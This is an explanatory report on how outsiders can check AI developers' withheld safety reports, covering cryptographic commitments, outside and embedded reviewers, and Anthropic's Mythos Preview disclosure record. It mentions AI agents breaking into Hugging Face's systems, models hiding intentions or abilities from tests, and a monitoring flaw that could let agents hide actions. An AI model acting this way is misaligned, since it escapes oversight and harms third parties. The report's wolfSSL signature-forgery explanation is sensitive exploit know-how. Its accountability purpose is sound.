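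A stronger arrangement is an append-only log run by an independent organisation. The operator regularly publishes one hash that summarises the entire log, along with a short proof that the new version contains the old one unchanged. If an entry disappeared or changed, the proof would fail. Web browsers rely on such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash from its ledger, and with an independent log outsiders could check that it keeps that promise.

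A log cannot show what a developer left out of it. Anthropic's April announcement described a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but Garrity could not find it in the ledger in June. The dashboard now lists the flaw, but any hash the ledger has for it became public only after the flaw did.

### Committing to a redacted report

A single hash of the full report is little use if the developer publishes the report with some passages removed. Outsiders need the complete text to recompute the hash, so keeping even one sentence permanently secret would prevent them from checking the rest.

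The developer can instead compute a separate hash for each paragraph, each with its own random string, and publish the list with the redacted report. Readers can check the public paragraphs immediately. When the developer releases paragraph 17 a year later, readers can check it even if paragraph 18 stays secret. The random strings matter here because a redacted paragraph may be as short and easy to guess as "We found no incidents."

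For a long report, the developer can use a Merkle tree to publish one hash instead of the list of paragraph hashes. The tree combines the paragraph hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until one hash is left. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses such a tree to commit to an AI model. The tree ties each value to its position, and the owner can reveal one value without revealing the others. To prove that a paragraph belongs to a report of 40 paragraphs, the developer needs to publish only the paragraph, its random string and at most six other hashes.

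With such a commitment, Anthropic could later release the redacted appendix of its February 2026 risk report and show that the text was the original. An outside reviewer who had read the full report could also state which hash that copy matched, so readers would know that the reviewer and the public had received the same version. The commitment would not show whether Anthropic was right to redact the appendix, or reveal anything about a paragraph the company deleted before computing the hashes.

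### Time-lock encryption

Unlike these methods, time-lock encryption forces a developer to publish. The developer publishes the document in encrypted form at the start, and the key becomes available on a set date even if the developer no longer wants to release the document.

One way to delay the opening of an encrypted document is to hide its key behind a calculation designed to take a set amount of time, which extra computers cannot shorten. The actual time is hard to predict. In 1999, the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. Another way is to rely on a group of organisations that jointly publish a new key at regular intervals. This gives a precise date, but enough members acting together could open the document early, and if the group shut down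 before that date, nobody could open it.

The greater problem is that the developer cannot postpone the release if it changes its mind. A lock that opened each of Anthropic's reports after 90 days would probably have exposed hundreds of flaws that attackers could still use, as would a strict legal deadline. Locking instructions for making a weapon in this way would be worse, because they might never stop being dangerous.

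Time-lock encryption is therefore suitable only for material that will certainly be safe to publish by the release date. Test scores, incident counts and a list of what the developer is withholding would usually qualify. For anything else, a custodian who can postpone publication once and must give a reason is safer, even though people can put pressure on a custodian. As with a hash, readers cannot tell whether an encrypted file contains anything of value until it is opened.

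### Proposals for AI test results

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups proposed ways to apply commitments to AI testing. The simplest would apply them to the test plan. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests of AI models, asks whether the testers used commitments such as "hashes of non-public preregistration". A developer could hash its list of planned tests before testing, then publish the list with the results so that readers could see which tests were missing. Because the list would be secret at first, it could use specific titles for tests that would need vague ones in a public register. The developer would still have to post the hash in a public log, because otherwise it could prepare several lists and publish the most flattering one.

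The format also includes questions about whether testers ran unreported tests on earlier versions of the model, and whether the results came from a different version than the one released. A developer can address the second question by publishing a commitment to the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* gives the example of an insurance company that passes an audit and then quietly switches to another model. If the company had committed to the first model, customers could detect the switch. In the procedure the paper describes, however, the company sees the audit data before it commits. Readers of an audit report should ask whether the developer committed to the model before seeing the audit data, because a developer that has seen the data can train a model to pass.

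*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) proposes that companies publish commitments to facts about their models, such as the training data, and be able to open these commitments to a regulator alone. The regulator could confirm that a confidential report was the one whose hash the company had published. The public would have to trust the regulator about the contents, but the company could not give the regulator one version and later publish another.

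Other researchers have tried to verify the test as well as the document. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a secure device to AI hardware that could certify that a test had been run on a particular model. The tester would not see the model, and the developer would not see the questions, so it could not train its model to hide a dangerous ability on them. Both would learn only the result. The device could also show that the developer had repeated a test at regular intervals during training.

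Google DeepMind has taken part in testing a system that uses encrypted computer memory and software that limits what each side can see. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports what it calls the first live deployment of such a system, on the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. In one test, the researchers ran private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. In another, they worked with Singapore's AI safety institute on a private set of prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

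This is stronger evidence than a hash of a report the developer wrote itself, because the developer cannot invent the score. But the model was already public. The method also suits tests that a computer can run and mark by itself. It would not help with an account of an incident, or with experts' judgement about whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon. A developer could also refuse to let anyone test a restricted model this way, or agree only if the result stayed private.

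## Using reviewers who have seen the withheld material

A hash can show that a developer has not changed a document, but not that the document is accurate or covers everything it should. To learn about either before the developer publishes, an observer needs an outside reviewer, meaning a person or body outside the company that has seen some of the withheld material. How much the reviewer's word is worth depends on the terms of the review:

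1. What did the reviewer see? It may have read a full report, a selection of the records behind it, or only the company's answers to questions.
2. Who chose the reviewer, and who paid for the work?
3. Could the reviewer test the model, or only read about it?
4. Could the developer edit the review or block it?
5. May the reviewer tell the public that something important is missing?

A favourable review means much more if the developer could not have blocked it. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews, six of them are critical, and it blocks those six. The public sees only the four favourable ones, however bad the other six were.

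### Who read the full Mythos Preview risk report

Before publishing its risk report on Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic showed the redacted passages to its internal Stress-Testing Team and to its technical employees more broadly. It wrote that the text "will be made available to some external reviewers" and that it would ask every reviewer, internal or external, whether the redactions were appropriate.

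Everyone Anthropic listed as having seen the text by then was therefore an employee. The company did not name the external reviewers, set a date for showing them the text or promise to publish their comments. No outside review of that report appears to have been published since. Until a named reviewer publishes one, observers should assume that nobody independent has vouched for the redactions.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body independent of Anthropic, tested Mythos Preview itself and reported in April that the model had completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. But even one success would have shown that the model could complete the attack, and the result does not depend on Anthropic's description of its own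 model. The test does not show what the redacted passages contain or how the model behaved inside the company.

### METR's reviews of redacted reports

METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed at least three of Anthropic's reports with access to material the public did not have. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage the company's work in a way that led to catastrophe. METR compared the full and public versions and asked four things about the redactions:

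- how much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind;
- whether the reasons it gave in public were accurate;
- whether it had balanced its own interests reasonably against the public's interest in openness;
- whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small and justified, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. Without that confirmation, readers could not have known whether the company had also made unmarked cuts. Some of the redacted text mattered to METR's assessment because it described how the models differed from their predecessors. At METR's suggestion, the public version mentions that Anthropic had shared this information with the reviewers.

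The review also led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, since such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found evidence that this might be wrong. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It managed only one interview, which turned up no substantial inconsistencies.

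METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the later report on Claude Opus 4.6, which has five redactions. Anthropic attributed four of them to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR read all five passages and had minor objections to two of the labels. One passage labeled "intellectual property" was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and the public safety redaction also protected the company's operational security. METR thought that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though the company could have released part of one with little harm to itself.

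This is good evidence about five passages, but a developer can also leave information out of a report without marking a redaction. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and METR did not assess whether those answers belonged in the report. METR's review discloses a few of the answers. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. The review also discloses that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems, so the model had probably performed worse than Anthropic reported.

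Some of METR's criticisms needed no special access. Anthropic relied heavily on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that, according to the public system card, five of the 16 had first said it could and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

In May, METR (2026) was harsher about one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the section's evidence did not support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out, including its own tests of the model. A reviewer that could only read the report would probably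 have disagreed with the conclusion.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's March review, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so observers could have noticed if none had appeared. In the end, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. The critical review in May makes it less likely that Anthropic suppresses reviews it dislikes, but it came out more than two months after the report it criticised, too late for anyone who had to judge the report in March.

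### Terms of the OpenAI incident investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three researchers, two from METR and one from the safety non-profit Redwood Research, work at its offices for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms they worked under in enough detail to answer all five questions.

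The researchers took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They could not run the main model involved in the attack or search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask OpenAI for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which are records of what an agent did and how it reasoned. After they noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, selected by a simple search.

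Wijk and colleagues then tested whether they had most of the evidence. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Observers should look for a similar check whenever a developer selects the records, because even an honest reviewer can be shown only the records that suit the developer.

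Nobody could read that many transcripts in six days, so the researchers delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but acknowledged they might have missed some.

The investigation was also narrow. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage was done and how good the company's own investigation was. The researchers also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full independent investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months. Anyone who cites the August report as an independent check on the whole incident therefore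 overstates what it covered.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. For example, it limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions except those they note. If OpenAI had insisted on an important cut and refused to let them describe it, they could have changed that statement to warn readers.

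A reviewer that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for future invitations. The researchers admit in a footnote that they worried a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions.

Companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could withdraw at any time and redact their own non-public information. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that "a number of interesting pieces of color" were removed without a note. The lack of a note in such a report therefore does not show that nothing is missing.

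### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside the company for months, with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to bringing them in, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Both companies have since signed agreements on quite different terms.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Illinois's ban on auditors with a financial interest in the developer will not apply, because it covers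 only the audits the state requires. Accenture may still do careful work, but an observer should give less weight to a favourable report from a company that could lose other business by writing an unfavourable one.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, the researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators in a middle tier see less but can publish without permission, while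 those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's consent to publish.

Reviewers' right to say that material was removed has already proved useful. METR spent months investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow this down. METR told readers that "some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted".

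Readers therefore know they cannot check an important part of the argument. It is less clear why Anthropic could remove it, since an analysis of bottlenecks does not obviously fit any of the three categories UA.News names. The full list of categories may be longer, or METR may have begun the work under other terms.

In an initial pilot from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. The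 evaluators had agreed not to disclose redactions independently, so readers can't reliably tell from the summary what OpenAI removed.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

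Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This rule only helps if employees are willing to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, staff may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

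thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI decides access according to "what each evaluation needs", whereas Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. On the published terms, this criticism is fair. An evaluator with general access can come across a problem nobody asked it to look for, which is much harder when it sees only the material for an agreed question.

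| Review | The developer's control over publication | What the reviewer may say about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| METR on the Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Could redact or veto the review | Whether the developer had redacted the review |
| METR and Redwood on the OpenAI incident, August 2026 | Could redact any non-public information | Whether any undescribed cut was important |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, October 2026 | Could redact a summary; full report stayed private | Nothing independently |
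| METR as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic | No veto; can request removals in narrow categories | What kind of information is missing and whether the removal was justified |
| Apollo as an embedded evaluator at OpenAI | Can request removal of confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How the cuts affect its conclusions |

### Glasswing partners as witnesses

Companies that use a restricted model can also report on it. A Glasswing partner knows how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms about the partner's code, how long its engineers took to confirm a finding, and when it first got access. The partner does not normally know what Anthropic's internal tests found or what other partners discovered.

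For the first weeks of the programme, partners could not freely share what they had learned. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that findings went to Anthropic rather than to other companies that might have the same flaws. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected in a letter to Amodei that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" (quoted in Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*).

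ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* quotes an Anthropic statement that Glasswing had never had a specific non-disclosure agreement, only the protections that partners had requested in their contracts. This does not really answer Gottheimer, because a clause in a general contract can silence a partner as effectively as a separate agreement. Partners plausibly wanted confidentiality, since few companies want others discussing flaws in their products. But a partner can want its own flaws kept secret without wanting a rule that stops it from warning others.

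*Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) presents Anthropic's looser terms for partners as a response to his letter. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* also dates the letter and the change to the same day. However, teiss reports that Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms a week earlier. The letter therefore probably did not cause the change, though Anthropic may already have known about Gottheimer's objection.

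The looser terms let partners share advice, tools and code as well as findings, and generally let them disclose that they belong to the programme. Until mid-May, observers could infer nothing from a partner's silence, because its contract may have required it. Since then, they have been able to infer only slightly more, because a company that found 500 flaws in its own product is free to say so but has little reason to.

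Praise from partners also needs to be read carefully. Those that speak up may be the ones with the best results, and a company that wants to keep its access has a reason to be polite. The most useful statements are specific and carry some risk for the partner, such as the number of false alarms its staff had to clear.

### Evidence on truth, completeness and timing

| Source | Whether a claim is true | Whether the account is complete | Whether it is on time |
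|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employees who read the full report | Weak evidence, since the developer employs them | Weak | None, unless they speak publicly |
| Government test of the model | Strong for the ability tested | None for the developer's own records | None |
| Reviewer who reads the full report | Good on reasoning; weaker on figures the reviewer cannot check | Strong for marked redactions, weak for facts never included | Little; the review often comes later |
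| Investigator given records of an incident | Strong on the agreed questions | Good within the scope if the reviewer checks the sample | Can date events in the records |
| Embedded evaluator | Potentially strongest | Potentially strongest, if access is broad | Can learn when the developer finished a report |
| Partner | Good for its own experience | Weak | Can date its own access |

The ratings for embedded evaluators are expectations based on their terms, because most of this work has just begun. For example, even if Apollo's four months started when OpenAI signed, they would not end until mid-March 2027.

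Reviewers help least with timing, because none of these arrangements lets them release the developer's own report when a deadline passes, as a custodian could. A partner can at least say when it first used the model, which may settle whether a legal duty to publish had already begun. An embedded evaluator may know that the company is holding back a promised report, ready for a month, until after a product launch.

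Whether an evaluator can tell anyone when a report was finished depends on its contract. If Apollo learned the date only from a conversation with an OpenAI employee, it could not repeat it unless OpenAI confirmed it. METR apparently could disclose the date of an Anthropic report, because the date is not customer data, legal advice or model architecture. An observer waiting for an overdue report from Anthropic should therefore ask METR as well as the company.

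## Following the Claude Mythos Preview promises to their deadlines

By mid-November 2026, most of the deadlines Anthropic set itself for Claude Mythos Preview had passed. An outsider can check them against Anthropic's own pages, saved copies of those pages, and counts other people made during that period.

| Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report publicly on Project Glasswing | 6 July 2026 | Partly kept: an update came out on 22 May, but it gives partners' findings mostly as totals |
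| Publish the documents behind the 15 April hashes | 20 August 2026 at the latest, for flaws reported by 7 April | Unknown |
| Publish reported flaws after 90 days | A separate date for each flaw | Missed for some flaws, by Anthropic's own account |
| Publish a full technical analysis of the wolfSSL flaw | "In the coming weeks" after 22 May | Partly kept |
| Announce any loosening of human review in advance | Before each change | Apparently missed |
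| Give "much more detail" about what Anthropic had learned | Once patches are "widely deployed" | Unknown, because outsiders cannot tell whether it is due |

### The report due on 6 July

The 22 May update touches on each subject named in the April promise. On lessons learned, Anthropic said that finding flaws had become easy and that checking, reporting and patching them was now the slow part. On fixes, it said that 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers had been patched. On improvements, it described scanning tools it was giving to customers' security teams and a partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project that supports open-source security.

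The update also included a figure missing from the April announcement. Reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. More than a third of the findings were therefore either false or less serious than the model had estimated. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this unflattering result.

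There are also good reasons not to count the update as the promised report. Anthropic called it "initial", did not mention the 90-day promise in it, and said that much more detail would follow. When Anthropic announced about 150 new partners on 2 June, it repeated the total of more than 10,000 serious flaws that the first group had found but did not break it down by partner. By mid-November, the only notice Anthropic had added to the programme's main page was dated 6 October and concerned access to the company's models. A July report could exist elsewhere on Anthropic's websites, but there was no mention of one on the page where the company made the promise.

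It is fairest to say that Anthropic partly kept this promise. It published something on each promised subject 45 days early, and the promise's loose wording in April required no more. But it did not publish the account of the partners' findings that a reader might have expected.

Anthropic promised to write practical recommendations with security organisations but never set a date for them. The May update advises developers to patch faster and companies to harden their networks. Anthropic acknowledged that this advice was not new and did not present it as joint work.

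Anthropic was quicker to provide access than information. In April, it said that security professionals could apply for exemptions from some of its safeguards, and the application programme had begun by 22 May. Access brings in customers, so a developer has more reason to provide it on time than to publish information on time.

### The fifteen April hashes

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For any flaw that Anthropic had reported by 7 April, the deadline was 20 August at the latest. Anthropic was still reporting other flaws, and outsiders cannot calculate the later deadlines for those.

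The surviving copy of the April post on Anthropic's main website, saved on 17 July, still shows all 15 hashes. It preserves only the text, so it would look the same even if Anthropic had turned a hash into a link. It also predates the 20 August limit by more than a month.

One hash does look late by Anthropic's usual practice. It covers a report on a critical flaw in a cryptography library. The flaw let attackers bypass certificate checks and became public on the morning of the announcement. If the patch came out that day, Anthropic's normal 45-day wait ended on 22 May. Eight weeks later the post still showed the hash, though Anthropic may still have been within its 135-day limit for publishing the document.

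Some of the other flaws have probably become public without anyone opening the April hashes. The table compares the descriptions in the April post with flaws that Anthropic listed on its dashboard on 2 November.

| What the hashes cover | Number of hashes | Similar flaw on the November dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser exploits | 2 | None identifiable |
| Virtual machine software | 1 | A flaw in Firecracker that lets a virtual machine reach the host's memory |
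| FreeBSD privilege escalation | 2 | A FreeBSD flaw that gives local users extra privileges |
| Linux privilege escalation | 4 | Two Linux flaws that give local users extra privileges |
| Phone lock-screen bypass | 1 | None; the dashboard covers open-source software only |
| Remote crash of an operating system | 1 | None, for the same reason |
| Cryptography libraries | 3 | Several, including certificate flaws in Botan and wolfSSL |
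| Linux logic error | 1 | None identifiable |

The Firecracker entry fits particularly well. In April, Anthropic described a flaw in virtual machine software written in a memory-safe language, and Firecracker is written in Rust, one of the languages the post discusses. But only the original documents can show whether these are the flaws Anthropic had in April.

### The wolfSSL analysis

Anthropic promised in May to publish its analysis of the wolfSSL flaw within weeks. By 27 August, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the ledger's page for the finding, included a public explanation. To decide how to hash a certificate, wolfSSL used a field in the certificate that an attacker could control. To decide how to check the signature, it used a different field, from the trusted authority's key, and it never compared the two. An attacker could choose a value that made wolfSSL skip the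 hashing, and the signature check then accepted an empty hash, which it treated as zero.

This was serious because it let an attacker forge a signature without the private key. To check a signature (r, s) on a hash e, ECDSA computes the point (e/s)G + (r/s)Q, where G is a fixed public point on a curve, Q is the signer's public key, and division is modular. It accepts the signature if the point's first coordinate equals r. When e is zero, the first term vanishes. An attacker can then pick any number k, use the first coordinate of kQ as r, and set s = r/k. The software computes kQ, whose first coordinate is r, and accepts the signature.

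A specialist could use this explanation to test the flaw, so Anthropic has delivered much of what it promised. However, Anthropic labels the text "sealed at approval", which suggests that it wrote the analysis for the maintainers before the patch, and therefore before the May promise. The promise is better described as "partly kept" than "kept", because readers who expected a new and fuller article may still be waiting for it.

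Other published findings contain much less. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes a weakness in how the same library encrypts data. Anthropic found it by reading the code and had not reproduced it by running the program. The page includes no input that triggers the flaw, but readers can request one by email. An auditor who counted both pages as "published" would miss the difference.

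### Reports that nobody checked first

In April, Anthropic said that contractors were validating every bug report by hand before it went out, and promised to announce any change to this process in advance.

On 22 May, the company disclosed that it had sent maintainers 1,129 reports without this check, 71% of the 1,596 it had sent by then. It estimated that 175 of the 1,129 described high- or critical-severity flaws. Neither the April post nor the May update refers to an earlier public notice.

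Anthropic can reply that the maintainers had asked for these reports. Human review was meant to protect maintainers from worthless reports, so a maintainer who waives it loses nothing. This justifies sending the reports but does not excuse the missing notice. The commitment covered "any changes" to the review process, and a reader who relied on the April post would have believed that people were checking every report.

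Anthropic announced its next change more openly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the company's 8 October launch of OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. The public therefore learned of the scanner when it launched, but Anthropic had already sent the unverified reports by then.

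The November dashboard lists far fewer direct reports, 3,225. Anthropic explains that it found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them. Adding the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger to the 3,225 gives 4,879, which is close to "nearly 5,000". Anthropic does not break the duplicates down by route, so the match could be a coincidence. If it is not, about a third of the unchecked reports duplicated another of Anthropic's findings, and human review might have caught them.

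### The ledger from May to November

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has tracked the ledger more closely than anyone else who has published on it. His counts and Anthropic's together show how it grew.

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the ledger | 1,611 | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,298 | 5,087 |
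| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The September figure for reports is the sum of Garrity's counts for two of the ledger's categories, 2,096 reported and 202 fixed. The other two columns use the dashboard's totals.

For November, Poireault gives Garrity's full breakdown of the ledger:

- 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked fixed
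- 217 marked fixed
- 193 not yet reported
- 1,654 duplicates
- 419 withdrawn

These add up to 7,349. Garrity's VulnCheck article, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), gives 1,654 duplicates in the text but 1,670 in a table, and only the lower number produces this total. The first two categories total 5,083 findings, four fewer than the dashboard's 5,087 reports, so the ledger and the dashboard nearly match on how many reports Anthropic had sent.

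They also help correct some published accounts of the numbers. VulnCheck describes all 7,349 entries as "made public", but Anthropic has not yet revealed the project or the type of flaw for most of them.

Many of the 5,276 entries in the first three categories are neither validated nor rejected, because Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without an independent check. But Poireault describes all three categories as validated and unique flaws.

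In its ledger, Anthropic marks a finding as "duplicate" if it repeats another of Anthropic's own and "withdrawn" if it repeats a known issue. The 1,654 duplicates are therefore little evidence of outside discoveries. Garrity interprets their rise as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, and he has found cases where this happened. But the duplicates show that Anthropic was poor at recognising its own repeats before sending them to maintainers.

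### Why there are 629 patches but 217 fixes

Garrity wrote in November that only 15 more flaws had been fixed since September. Over the same period, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208. Both numbers come from Anthropic.

The most likely reason is that the dashboard and the ledger track different stages. Anthropic adds a flaw to the dashboard's patch count once a maintainer releases a fix. It appears to mark the ledger entry as fixed only when it reveals the finding, normally 45 days after the fix. On 2 November, findings patched after 18 September might therefore not have been revealed yet. This delay could account for many of the 208 newer patches.

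The usual wait cannot explain the whole gap. The dashboard already counted 421 patches when Garrity published his analysis on 8 September, so those patches were all at least 55 days old by 2 November. Yet the ledger listed only 217 entries as fixed. Unless Anthropic later dropped some of the 421 as duplicates, at least 204 patched flaws had passed the usual wait without being marked fixed.

Some of those flaws may fall under the policy's exceptions, such as the one for very widely used software. Poor record-keeping may explain others. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has Claude search for patches, and the result may appear on the dashboard before it appears in the ledger. In September, Garrity found that Anthropic's separate list of CVEs (the standard public identifiers for software flaws) had 70 entries while the main ledger had 82. The two lists of security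 advisories on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, also differed, with 49 in one and 77 in the other.

The remaining possibility is that Anthropic was late in publishing. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 204 flaws belong in each group, because the ledger does not give patch dates for hidden findings. These 204 deserve more attention than the thousands of unpatched flaws, because the main reason for keeping them secret probably no longer applies.

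### Slow fixing and late publication

On 2 November, 4,458 of the 5,087 reported flaws had no known patch. Most of these cases do not break a promise, although critics often cite the figure as a failure of Project Glasswing. Anthropic cannot patch other people's software and never promised that maintainers would do so within 90 days. The number of reports had also more than doubled since early September, so more than half were probably still inside the 90-day period.

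Anthropic's figures can also make fixing look faster than it is. In its May update, Anthropic gives two weeks as the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw. At the time of the update, 455 of the 530 such flaws it had reported were still unpatched. The average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, so it leaves out the slow cases.

Anthropic is responsible for late publication because it can publish a flaw after 90 days even without a patch. In June, Garrity counted 10 hidden findings that had passed 90 days and another 168 that would do so within a month. He did not state which date he counted from, and if it was the date of discovery rather than the date of the report, some of the 178 were not yet due.

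Garrity called the following month "the real test", and Anthropic failed it in one respect by leaving the ledger unchanged until 26 August. Any finding due by early July therefore stayed hidden there for at least seven more weeks, even if the maintainer had published an advisory elsewhere. When Anthropic updated the ledger, it gave some findings a reveal date earlier than the day they appeared, so an auditor who trusted those dates would think Anthropic had disclosed the findings sooner than it did.

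The totals give a rough idea of how many findings were affected. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May, so the 90-day period had ended for all of them by 20 August. The ledger that Garrity examined in September listed 202 entries as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and 2 as duplicates. Even if all 449 came from the reports sent by 22 May, at least 1,147 others were more than 90 days old and had none of these labels.

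This suggests that a nontrivial number of disclosures were overdue, though not necessarily all 1,147. Anthropic later identified many more duplicates, some maintainers may have received extensions, and the company may have revealed some flaws that were still unpatched. Anthropic admitted in November that it had missed some deadlines.

### The critics' case

Bruce Schneier (2026) raised an early objection in June, writing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" because so few of the flaws had patches. He considered it a serious problem that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect asked readers to trust it.

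The low patch count is easier to explain than Schneier suggested, since most of the reports were only weeks old and some maintainers already had too much work. His complaint about the missing details was better founded, because Anthropic had published almost nothing about individual partners' findings. He also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but one of his readers pointed out that nobody could be sure of that either without the missing data.

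Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. Most of the tests measured the ability to exploit flaws, while Schneier's claim was about finding them, so the conclusion does not directly contradict his.

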